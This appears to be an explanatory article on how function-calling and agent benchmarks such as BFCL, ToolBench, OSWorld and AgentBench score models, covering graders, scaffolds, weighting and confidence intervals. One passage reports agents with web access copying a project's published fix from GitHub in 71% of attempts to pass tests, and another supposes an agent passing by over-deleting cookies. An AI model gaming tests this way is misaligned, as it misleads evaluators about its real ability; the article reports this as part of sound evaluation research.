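# Function-calling and agent benchmarks: what they measure and why most report a single score without a confidence interval

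## How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for marking them, which researchers use to measure how well an AI system gets things done with software. These systems run on large language models, which by themselves only produce text. To let a model act, a developer describes some tools to it and sets a format for using them. The model can then write a function call (also known as a tool call), which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and passes back the result. Repeating this exchange lets the model work through a job of many steps, such as repairing a bug or changing a customer's booking.

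Function-calling suites test whether a model writes the correct call, while agent benchmarks test whether it completes the task. Both usually give each model a single percentage score. Companies and governments compare these scores, often when they differ by only a few points. How much such a difference means depends on how the scores were produced.

Most benchmarks have the same parts, though the names vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. The task plays out in an environment, meaning whatever the system can look at and change: a database, a website, a whole virtual computer. The code around the model that supplies prompts and tools, manages context and decides when to stop is the scaffold, and an agent is a model together with its scaffold. Each attempt leaves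 a trajectory, the full record of model outputs, tool calls and environment responses. A grader, which may be a program or a second model, then marks the attempt as pass or fail. (Many sources say "harness" for scaffold. Anthropic's engineers also use "evaluation harness" for the separate software that launches the attempts and adds up the verdicts, which is a good reason to keep the two words apart.)

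### A function call and its answer key

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used function-calling suite. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a library of tests that the UK government publishes, shows one of its items in full. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives this request and a description of one tool, written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The description gives the tool's name, `calc_binomial_probability`, its purpose, and three required arguments: the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k`, and the probability of success `p`.

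The answer key holds one call, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and the item demands an exact match. A model that writes `p=60`, having copied the percentage as it stood, fails. So does a model that ignores the tool and works out the odds in prose, even if it gets them right. (They are about 0.13%. The item tests the call, and the arithmetic is the tool's business.)

Often more than one call would be correct, so even grading that looks mechanical depends on someone deciding in advance which calls the answer key accepts. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation for another version of the suite, includes an item about the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The tool takes an optional third argument for the unit, and the key accepts either the word "units" or an empty value. A model that fills in "cm" fails because it has made up a unit. On a literal reading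 of the key, a model that fills in "unit" also fails, though a user wouldn't mind that answer.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that grades such calls by parsing each one into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the call's parts, and checking those parts. The method extends easily to thousands of functions because nobody has to get each function running first.

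### A task with many steps

In both of those items, the test ends after the model writes one call. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead gave agents 369 tasks to do on a real Ubuntu desktop running in a virtual machine. In one task, a user asks for help removing all the "tracking things" that Amazon might have saved. The agent has to work out that this means cookies, the small records that websites leave in a browser.

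Before the attempt, the benchmark's software restores the machine from a snapshot so every agent starts from the same state. The agent then gets the instruction and a first observation, which can be a screenshot, a text listing of the elements on the screen (the accessibility tree), or both. It replies with an action, written as a line of code that clicks at some coordinates, types text or presses keys. The machine carries out the action, and the agent gets a new observation. The agent might open the browser's settings, find the page for site data, search for Amazon and press delete, each of which takes one or more actions. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible, or when it runs out of steps. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15.

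Only then does the grader start work. A script retrieves the browser's cookies from the machine and checks whether Amazon's have gone. Whether the agent *thinks* it succeeded has no bearing on the verdict for this task. (The benchmark also includes 30 tasks that nobody could complete, for instance because the user asks for a feature that the software no longer has or never had. There FAIL is the right answer. Some other tasks allow partial credit.)

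When a benchmark checks the final state, researchers don't have to anticipate every way of reaching it, and an agent that uses keyboard shortcuts instead of menus isn't marked down. But the check covers only what its designers thought to inspect. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies and the script checks only for those, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass, even though the user would have to log back in everywhere.

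### Whose score it is

A success rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. Xie and colleagues had to decide what input the model received and how long it had. For instance, they gave it the three most recent observations and actions, and truncated inputs that were too long. OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree.

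A score therefore belongs to a model in a particular scaffold with particular settings. Even settings that seem minor can affect it, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a coding model called DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem in a real software project and is graded by the project's tests. In one scaffold, the model averaged 20.4% at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1, with ten runs at each setting. Another model in the same scaffold showed no significant difference between its two temperature settings.

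Researchers disagree more about how much the scaffold matters. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the spread between the best and worst language model was 5.2 times the spread between the best and worst scaffold.

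Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same agent with nothing changed, a control that most of these comparisons lack. Across seven models and three scaffolds, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating the run did. A scaffold effect measured from one run on each side is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Some effects remained, but in opposite directions. The scaffold OpenCode trailed both rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not resume replies that had hit a length limit, and led one of those rivals by 14 points with another model. The model usually matters more than the scaffold, but a reader who knows only the model's name can't tell whether the scaffold added nothing or a dozen points.

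### From verdicts to a percentage

A run is one attempt at every task in a benchmark. Its success rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the total number of tasks. A second run will probably give a different rate, because the model's output varies between attempts. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs differed by a few percentage points.

Each task has its own probability of success for a given agent, which Anthropic says might be 90% on one task and 50% on another. The average of these probabilities over all tasks is pass@1, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. It can't be observed directly, so it is estimated from runs. If the agent succeeds in seven of ten runs of a task, that task contributes 0.7 to the estimate. With only one run, each task contributes either 0 or 1, so the estimate is noisier but still fair. Most papers on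 agents report this single-run estimate as pass@1.

The main score on a leaderboard is an aggregate that summarises results on all the tasks. Often it is the plain success rate, but it can also be a weighted average, so the same verdicts can produce different scores that are all correct. The version of BFCL that EvalScope documents has 4,441 items in 17 categories, the largest with 1,053 items and the smallest with 16. Counting every item equally gives the largest category about 66 times the influence of the smallest, while counting every category equally makes each item in the smallest category affect the total as much as about 66 items in the largest.

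### The standard error

An agent that passes 400 of 500 tasks has a success rate of 80%. How far that could be from the true value depends on how the true value is defined. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) proposes treating the questions in a test as a draw from a much larger "question universe" and defining the true value as the average score over that universe. Another draw of 500 tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and so would another attempt at the same 500. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated score and the true value due to this kind of chance.

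For pass-or-fail marks the calculation is short. Write p for the success rate and n for the number of tasks. A single mark, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and taking the square root returns it to the units of the score:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

This is the formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), with the observed success rate used in place of the unknown p. In the example, it gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or 1.8 percentage points. Averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

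Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many tasks. For an agent with an 80% success rate, going from 500 tasks to 2,000 would narrow the interval to 1.8 points either way. The success rate also affects the width, though less. On 500 tasks, the interval is about 4.4 points either way for an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and 1.9 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

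Groups of related tasks, comparisons between two agents on the same tasks, and small benchmarks all need a different calculation from the simple formula for a confidence interval. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, which is partly a fiction. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from popular Python projects and aren't a random sample of all programming, so the interval applies at best to tasks of the same kind.

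### What an interval leaves out

The formula accounts for chance but not for errors that always push the score in the same direction. Suppose the agent in the example really solved 425 of the 500 tasks, but the grader wrongly rejected 25 of its solutions. Its score should have been 85%, but the benchmark reported 80%, with an interval that stops at 83.5%. Making the benchmark ten times larger with the same rate of grading errors would narrow the interval to between 78.9% and 81.1%, but it would still be centered on the wrong score.

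Faults in a benchmark can distort its scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic says one of its researchers then found a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, as well as ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random results no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, it is unclear how much of the 53-point difference came from the faults, but their effect was systematic rather than a matter of chance.

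Systematic error can also raise an agent's score. In early runs, Liu and Han gave agents access to the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A copied fix passes the tests just as an original one does, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed the agents' web access.

Other faults are small and unrelated to what counts as a correct answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 tasks in several scaffolds, two of which used a different copy of the software Node from the one the grader used. In 13 of some 3,850 attempts in those two scaffolds, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy, and the grader crashed. These crashes were too few to matter much, but they affected only agents in those two scaffolds.

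### Scores a few points apart

A company might have to choose between two agents that score 80% and 83% on the same 500 tasks. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points and its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +7.8 points, so the agent with the lower score could be the better one. Comparing the two task by task usually narrows this range, but Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks, such a comparison has only a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. Yet Bjarnason and colleagues observe that a reported gain of 3% might justify adopting a new model.

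If the company is worried about chance, it can pay for more attempts or more tasks, or treat the agents as tied and buy the cheaper one. None of these steps fixes a faulty grader, because someone has to read trajectories to find the fault. A fault that affects both agents equally may leave their ranking unchanged, but that isn't guaranteed. The evaluation organisation METR found that agents were instructed to reach a certain score in some of its tasks, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

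The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models for compliance with banking conduct rules, on 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. The model qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with 93.6% in a scaffold that included a reviewer, and last with 82.1% in one where it could reach the bank's policy only through search. The intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the exact ranks deserve little weight, but a bank that saw results from only one of these two scaffolds would have misjudged the model.

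For people who judge risk, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives assessing cyber misuse risk as one reason to run agent benchmarks. In that assessment a low score is reassuring, but a grader that rejects working attacks will also produce a low score. More runs would not correct this error, and would make the score look more certain. The network advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample of attempts.

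## Function-calling suites from 2023 to 2025: API-Bank, ToolBench and BFCL

A grader can check a function call by running it and inspecting the result, asking a second model to judge it, or comparing it with an answer key. API-Bank, ToolBench and the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) each relied mainly on a different one of these methods, and researchers were still using all three suites in 2026.

### API-Bank

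Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, interviewed more than 500 people about what they would want from a model with tools. Some had two or three tools in mind and others hundreds. Some were happy to break a complicated request into steps themselves, while others expected the model to do it. Li and colleagues turned these differences into three levels of difficulty:

- Call: the model sees descriptions of a few tools and has to call the right one with the right arguments.
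- Retrieve and call: the model doesn't know which tools exist. It has to find a suitable one with a search tool, then call it.
- Plan, retrieve and call: the user makes one complicated request, and the model has to find and call several tools in sequence.

The search tool takes a few keywords from the model, compares them numerically with every tool's description, and returns only the closest match.

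Engineers spent 98 working days building API-Bank's 73 executable tools, which do jobs such as booking a hotel or deleting an alarm. Where a tool needed outside information, such as search results, they recorded the answers once and stored them in the tool so that every model would get the same ones. Annotators then wrote 400 dialogues between a user and an assistant, at about $8 per dialogue, and Li and colleagues kept 314, which contain 753 calls. Of the benchmark's three levels, the first has 214 dialogues and the other two have 50 each.

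To grade a call, the software first resets the tools' databases to their starting contents. It then checks whether the model's call makes the same database queries or changes as the annotator's call and returns the same result. The score is the share of calls that pass. (Li and colleagues also scored the model's written replies, by how much of their wording overlaps with a reference reply. That figure is separate.)

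GPT-4 got 60.2% of calls right overall and GPT-3.5 got 47.2%. GPT-3, an older model not trained to follow instructions, got 0.6%. Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Alpaca, on dialogues they had generated for the purpose. The resulting model, Lynx, got 39.6%, up from Alpaca's 15.2%. These results are now of historical interest only, but GPT-4 oddly did best at the third level, which should be the hardest. It scored 70.0% there, against 63.7% at the first level and 37.0% at the second. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is good at planning. That might explain why it beat GPT-3.5 by 48 points at the third level, but not why it scored higher when tasks also required planning.

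The third level is also small. Every model's score there is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with each of the 50 dialogues counting once. If so, GPT-4 passed 35 of 50, and the simple formula gives an interval from about 57% to 83%. Li and colleagues reported no intervals or repeated runs.

They did publish a breakdown of errors for three models, which few early benchmarks had:

| Error type | Alpaca | Lynx | GPT-4 |
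|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 36.77% | 5.29% | – |
| Tool name differs from the annotator's ("API hallucination") | 15.93% | 61.38% | – |
| Call triggers a software exception | – | 16.40% | – |
| Invalid arguments | 7.96% | 8.47% | 7.14% |
| Unparseable call | 23.65% | 6.88% | 17.86% |
| Missing arguments | 1.17% | 1.59% | 7.14% |
| Failed search for a tool | – | – | 67.86% |
| Sum | 85.48% | 100.01% | 100.00% |

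The figures are percentages of each model's errors, without counts. GPT-4's percentages are consistent with 19, 5, 2 and 2 errors out of 28, or a multiple of those counts, and Lynx's are consistent with a total of 189 errors. Alpaca's percentages leave about 15% of its errors unaccounted for.

Li and colleagues define "API hallucination" as any call to a tool other than the annotator's, even when the tool exists. GPT-4's calls were sometimes unparseable because it made several at once, which the prompt forbade and the grader couldn't parse. The same behaviour would have earned points on BFCL, released a few months later, in the categories that require several calls at once.

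API-Bank is in English only. Its tools never change or go offline, so its scores are repeatable, but it doesn't test how a model handles changes and outages, which are common in real software. Researchers still use it for the narrow purpose of testing whether a model fills in single calls correctly. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), for example, reports API-Bank results alongside those of newer suites.

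### ToolBench and the trouble with live tools

ToolBench, introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), uses far more tools than the 73 that one team built for API-Bank. Its tools come from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer web APIs. (An API is an interface through which one program requests data or a service from another.) The researchers gathered 53,190 APIs, filtered out unreliable ones, and kept 16,464 in 49 categories, such as weather, finance and social media. ChatGPT then wrote requests for these APIs to serve, some needing only one tool and others a combination.

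Nobody can write a lasting answer key for such a benchmark, because some answers, such as today's weather, change every day and many different sequences of calls can lead to them. Qin and colleagues therefore also used ChatGPT as the grader. The pass rate is the share of requests that the agent completed within a limited budget, and the win rate is how often ChatGPT rated the agent's solution above that of a fixed reference agent. ChatGPT's judgments matched those of human annotators on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of preferences.

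Qin and colleagues tested each model in two scaffolds. In the plain one, known as ReACT, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools along a single path. In the other, a tree search, the model can abandon a path that isn't working, go back and try something else. The average pass rates were:

| Model | Plain loop | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |

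ChatGPT with tree search did better than GPT-4 without it. A tree search makes more calls, so some of the gain could come from having more tries. To check this, Qin and colleagues repeated ChatGPT's plain loop until it had cost as much as the search, and counted a pass if any attempt worked. In that experiment, the pass rate was 35.3% for the plain loop, 44.5% for the repeated loop and 63.8% for the tree search.

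Qin and colleagues had the judge grade several times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency. They describe no repeated runs of the agents in the main comparison and published no confidence intervals. In all but one of the main tests, they gave the agents the right APIs at the start, so the agents didn't have to find them among the 16,464 available.

In February 2024, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues) reran ChatGPT three times on one group of 200 tasks and got mostly lower scores than Qin and colleagues had reported. With the plain loop, the original score was 41.5%, and the reruns gave 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5%. With tree search, the original was 54.5%, and the reruns gave 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe this as a notable decline for every method, but the evidence is stronger for the plain loop, since one tree-search rerun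 scored slightly above the original.

Many of the tools in ToolBench had stopped working. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 write calls to the benchmark's APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. The rest failed because the API was unavailable or the benchmark's key no longer gave access to it. To measure how much this matters, they disabled 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked, and the agents' scores fell substantially. An agent could therefore score lower in 2024 than in 2023 because some APIs had shut down.

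The judge caused a separate problem. Under ToolBench's rules, it first decided whether a task was solvable with the tools provided. If it labelled the task unsolvable, the agent passed whatever it had done, and if it was unsure, the result could be random. In the first rerun of the tree search, the judge found that 17 of 200 answers solved their task, but the pass rate was 50.5%, mainly because the judge had labelled 68 tasks unsolvable. In the first rerun of the plain loop, it labelled only 23 unsolvable, though the tasks were the same. Across all the reruns, the number of solved answers hardly differed between the scaffolds (16 to 20 for the plain loop, 17 to 22 for the search). Most of the tree search's apparent advantage on this group therefore came from how the judge classified the tasks.

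Guo and colleagues also had three people label a sample of the judge's decisions. ChatGPT was right about solvability in 65% of cases, about whether an answer solved the task in 68%, and about which of two answers was better in 56%, where random guessing would get 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 87.1% and 80.3% agreement that Qin and colleagues had found. The samples were different, and tree-search answers may be harder to judge, but there is little evidence that either explains the gap.

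### StableToolBench

To stop the drift, Guo and colleagues put a server between the agent and the tools. When the agent makes a call, the server first looks for the same call in a store of about 165,000 recorded responses. If it finds none, it tries the real API. If that fails too, GPT-4 generates a plausible response from the API's documentation. The server saves whatever came back, so the next agent to make that call gets the same response.

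Guo and colleagues also fixed the list of tasks. Three models voted on which were solvable, leaving 765 of the original 1,100, and the agent no longer gets automatic credit for the others. GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT as the judge. With these changes, scores stayed within their usual variation even when the researchers disabled half of the working tools.

The invented responses are a limited weakness because the simulator only has to return plausible data, such as a realistic temperature rather than today's actual one. Three annotators compared 70 real responses with simulated ones and had trouble telling them apart, and a reviewer who checked 50 of those simulated responses found 90% of them reasonable given the documentation. But the benchmark no longer tests whether the user would have got a true answer.

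GPT-4, the new judge, was modestly better than ChatGPT at its main job of deciding whether an answer solves the task. GPT-4 was right in 74% of 50 cases and ChatGPT in 68%, a difference of three cases. GPT-4 was much better at comparing two answers, with 78% accuracy against ChatGPT's 56%.

Other suites lack error bars, but Guo and colleagues print a "±" after each pass rate, such as 63.0 ± 1.1 for GPT-3.5 with tree search. It reflects only the judge's inconsistency, because they ran each agent once and had GPT-4 grade that single run three times. It leaves out variation between runs of the agent and the error from having only 765 tasks, for which the simple formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 points.

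The scores in their paper may also still have depended on the judge. In the main results, GPT-3.5 with tree search (63.0%) beats GPT-4 with tree search (58.5%), which reverses the order in *ToolLLM*. In other experiments, apparently judged by an earlier release of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 scored between 67% and 69% and GPT-4 between 70% and 71%. The ± on these figures was about 1 point. If the change of judge was responsible, it shifted GPT-4's score by more than ten times that margin and changed which model won.

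Both versions were still in use in 2026. *ToolGate* (2026) uses the original ToolBench, while *ParaTool* (2026) uses StableToolBench. *Notation Matters* (2026) compares formats for writing tool calls, using GPT-4 to judge some models and a version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge the rest. Each model has the same judge for every format, so the scores can be used to compare formats, but not to rank the models, because the judges differ between models. A list of top StableToolBench scores from different papers would be of little use for the same reason.

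### BFCL and syntax-tree matching

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, which had already trained a model called Gorilla to write function calls, avoided both the live tools and the judge. By March 2024, the team also ran a public leaderboard, where Gorilla was then the only non-proprietary model in the top ten (Willison, 2024, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*).

BFCL's main method is to compare the structure of a call with an answer key. The item about a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5 shows how this works. The tool, `calculate_triangle_area`, requires `base` and `height` as whole numbers and accepts `unit` as optional text. Suppose the model replies with `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)`. The grader then goes through these checks:

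1. It parses the reply into a syntax tree, which holds the function's name and each argument with its value. Spacing and punctuation no longer matter after this step. A reply that isn't valid code fails here.
2. It compares the function's name with the one in the key.
3. It checks the arguments. Both required ones are present. If the model had left out `height`, or added a `width` that the tool doesn't have, it would fail.
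4. It checks types. The number 10 is acceptable, but "10" in quotation marks is text, so it would fail.
5. It looks up each value in a list of accepted values. The key accepts only 10 for `base` and only 5 for `height`. For `unit` it accepts "units" or nothing, so the model was free to leave it out.

*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) gives some of the rules a call must meet to pass, for instance that the items in a list must be in the right order. If a request needs several calls, the model gets credit only when all of them are right.

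If the model had written `calculate_triangle_area(base=5, height=10)`, the tool would have returned the same area, 25, but the reply would have failed at the last step. The grader never runs the tool, so it can't detect that the mistake is harmless.

Early versions of BFCL had a second set of items for which the grader ran the call. *HyFunc* (2026) describes these as a separate part of the expert-written items. The question about the loaded die comes from this part. Running the call lets the grader accept differences that don't affect the result, but somebody has to keep every function working, and failures to do so made ToolBench's scores unreliable.

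### Four versions in two years

BFCL has changed so much between versions that its name alone doesn't identify the test. The official software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists what each version added.

V1 contained items written by the Berkeley team and other experts. In the simplest category, the model gets one tool and must make one call. In "multiple", it must choose the right tool from several. In "parallel", it must call one tool several times, for example to get the weather in several cities, and "parallel multiple" combines the two. No call in these items depends on the result of an earlier one, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* points out. A model could therefore score 100% on them without reading what a tool returned.

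V2 added "live" items, based on tools and requests that companies and open-source developers had contributed. "Live" here means that the requests came from real users; the grader still doesn't run the tools. These items fall into the same categories as the expert-written ones, which became known as "non-live". BFCL also has items for which none of the available tools is suitable and the correct response is to make no call.

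V3 moved from single requests to conversations. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes 200 of the new tasks, most with 3 to 10 turns, in simulated systems that include a file system, a social media service and a support desk. A user might ask the model to find a file, move it to another folder and post about it. These tasks run the model's calls, and according to EvalScope, the grader checks the state of the simulated system at the end of each turn, much as the desktop benchmark OSWorld checks for cookies. Other categories withhold a tool or a piece of information that the model needs, or hide the task in a long context.

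The team announced V4 on July 17, 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code. V4 added questions that require several web searches, tasks in which the model has to store information and retrieve it later, and a test of format sensitivity, which is how much a model's results change when the format of the prompt changes.

The web searches go through a commercial search service, so their results can change from month to month, a problem BFCL had avoided until then. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* warns that the scores may all be zero if the user hasn't set up an access key for the service or has run out of credit. Gorilla's software also counts any category that hasn't run as zero when it calculates the total. A reader who sees only the total can't distinguish a model that searches badly from one that was tested without working search access.

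### Rebuilding a V4 total

V4's overall score is a weighted average of five groups:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

The agentic score is the unweighted average of the web search and memory scores. The hallucination group contains the items where the model should make no call, which the leaderboard lists under "irrelevance". The total excludes format sensitivity and a small category of live items in which the model should recognise that a tool is relevant.

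LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026), a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, copied a number of rows from the official leaderboard on October 26, 2026. One is for GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in its reasoning mode. Its score works out as follows:

| Group | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (web search 77.50, memory 55.70) | 66.60 | 40% | 26.640 |
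| Multi-turn | 68.00 | 30% | 20.400 |
| Live | 80.90 | 10% | 8.090 |
| Non-live | 87.56 | 10% | 8.756 |
| Hallucination | 84.96 | 10% | 8.496 |
| Total | | | 72.382 |

The leaderboard gives 72.38, so the formula and the published components agree.

The weights have a large effect. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, scores slightly higher than GLM-4.6 on both live items (82.01) and non-live items (88.77). But it scores only 21.50 on web search and 26.67 on memory, and its total is 48.71, nearly 24 points below GLM-4.6. With equal weights for the five groups, the gap would be about 14 points. There are good reasons to give the harder groups more weight. Patil and colleagues found that the best models already did very well on single calls but had trouble with memory, long conversations and deciding when not to act, so the older groups no longer separate strong models. Still, the weights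 of 40, 30 and 10 are choices, and other reasonable weights would produce different gaps.

They also put a lot of weight on few items. The web-search scores that LLM Reference copied are all whole or half percentages, which fits a set of 200 items. If the set is that size, each correct web-search answer adds a tenth of a point to the total, and ten lucky answers add a whole point.

Some of the component scores are hard to believe as measures of ability. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scores 28.12 on multi-turn tasks, while Nanbeige4-3B, which has about three billion parameters and can run on a laptop, scores 51.12. The small model may have had more practice on tasks of this type, or GPT-5.2 may often do something that the checks mark as wrong, such as asking the user a question before it acts. The grader may also be at fault, since auditors have found wrong verdicts in BFCL.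 GPT-5.2 ranks 16th with a total of 55.87, but with GLM-4.6's multi-turn score its total would be about 68 and it would rank near the top.

None of the rows LLM Reference copied includes an interval or a number of runs. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, which documents a version of the suite in NVIDIA's software, lists a standard deviation for response times but only a single score for accuracy. The format-sensitivity test is the closest V4 comes to measuring how much a score varies, but its result isn't counted in the total. The simple formula also isn't enough to calculate an error bar for a weighted total, because each group has its own size and error.

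### What people mean by a BFCL score in late 2026

The official leaderboard was last updated on April 12, 2026, six months before LLM Reference copied it. GLM-4.6 was in fourth place. The highest V4 score on LLM Reference's own list is 77.5, so scores on the suite as a whole can still rise, unlike those on the single-call items. But the list doesn't show how newer models would do, and the site doesn't record who ran the tests for the highest entries or which scaffold they used.

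Developers still publish their own V4 scores, but their settings vary. Sarvam reports 62.4 for a model allowed up to 20 steps per user turn, with three items excluded. InclusionAI reports 60.78 for a model running inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Aleph Alpha reports 61.4 for Kolibri-1 in a compressed format and 60.4 in a more precise one. Compression doesn't usually improve a model, so the one-point difference is probably noise.

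Even on the official leaderboard, each row describes a model in a particular mode. The model either uses its built-in format for function calls or gets the tool descriptions as ordinary text and writes the call in its reply. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models in both modes where possible and reported the better result. This favors models tested in both modes over those tested in one, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be too high.

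Researchers also choose which parts of BFCL to use. *ParaTool* leaves out the two easiest categories, in which the request makes it obvious which tool to use. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses three of the expert-written categories and its own checker, which requires an exact match with one correct answer. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports results on "BFCL v4" from 309 items, also with its own scorer. All of those items come from live and non-live categories, which together make up 20% of the official total. The sample has no web search, memory tasks or conversations, so it leaves out everything that V3 and V4 added.

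These choices are all sensible for their experiments, and a comparison within one paper can be sound, but comparing scores across papers can mislead. A score of 85% on single calls and a score of 62% on the official V4 formula could come from the same model. Qwen3-32B, for example, averages about 85% on live and non-live items, but its V4 total is below 49%.

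## Multi-step benchmarks of 2023 and 2024: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench and OSWorld

From the summer of 2023, while the function-calling suites were still being developed, several research groups released benchmarks whose tasks were whole jobs, such as finding a customer's email address in a shop's records or fixing a bug. The first scores on these benchmarks are long out of date, but later benchmarks reused many of their tasks and graders.

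### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests 27 language models in eight environments. Three involve technical work: a Linux command line, a set of databases, and a knowledge graph (a large network of linked facts). Three are games: a card game, a text simulation of a household, and lateral thinking puzzles, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to work out the story behind an odd situation. The other two are web shopping and web browsing. The model receives everything as text. *AgentBench* adapts its household, shopping and browsing tasks from older benchmarks.

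| Environment | Test tasks | Measure | Average model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 144 | Success rate | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Databases | 300 | Success rate | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | Overlap with the right answers | 13.9 | 58.8 |
| Card game | 20 | Reward | 12.0 | 74.5 |
| Puzzles | 50 | Share of the story recovered | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| Household | 50 | Success rate | 13.0 | 78.0 |
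| Web shopping | 200 | Reward | 30.7 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | 177 | Share of single steps right | 11.6 | 29.0 |

Only three of these measures are success rates. In web shopping, the reward is the share of the user's requirements that the chosen product meets, scaled down if it is the wrong kind of product. In an example from the prompt, the user wants a certain long-lasting perfume in a 6.76-ounce bottle for under $100. If this counts as three requirements (one attribute, one option and a price), a model that buys the same perfume in the 2.5-ounce size gets two thirds of the credit.

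In the web browsing task, the model sees a saved copy of a page and the actions so far, then picks the next action from a shortlist. It gets credit if a human demonstrator took the same action at that point. Liu and colleagues scored single steps because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of the whole tasks.

To get one number out of all this, they divide a model's score in each environment by the average score of the 27 models there, then average the eight results:

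overall = average over environments of (model's score ÷ average model's score)

This is the same as weighting each environment by the reciprocal of its average score. Two environments are enough to show what it does. GPT-3.5 is much better than Anthropic's Claude Instant at shopping, and Claude Instant is slightly better at puzzles:

| | Puzzles | Web shopping | Plain average | Weighted average |
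|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 3.5 | 30.7 | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 64.1 | 37.3 | 2.54 |
| Claude Instant | 12.6 | 49.7 | 31.2 | 2.61 |

For GPT-3.5, the weighted figure comes from 10.5 ÷ 3.5 = 3.00 and 64.1 ÷ 30.7 = 2.09, which average 2.54. Claude Instant gets 3.60 and 1.62, which average 2.61. So GPT-3.5 leads by six points on a plain average and trails slightly on the weighted one. (Over all eight environments there is no such doubt: GPT-3.5 scores 2.32 and Claude Instant 1.60.)

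The weights have a fair rationale, since environments where every model scores high would dominate a plain average. But they also give a lot of influence to the environments where the models of 2023 scored worst. Fully solving one more puzzle raises a model's score as much as solving about 22 more database tasks. If every measure can reach 100, a perfect agent would score about 10.1, and over a third of that would come from 50 puzzles.

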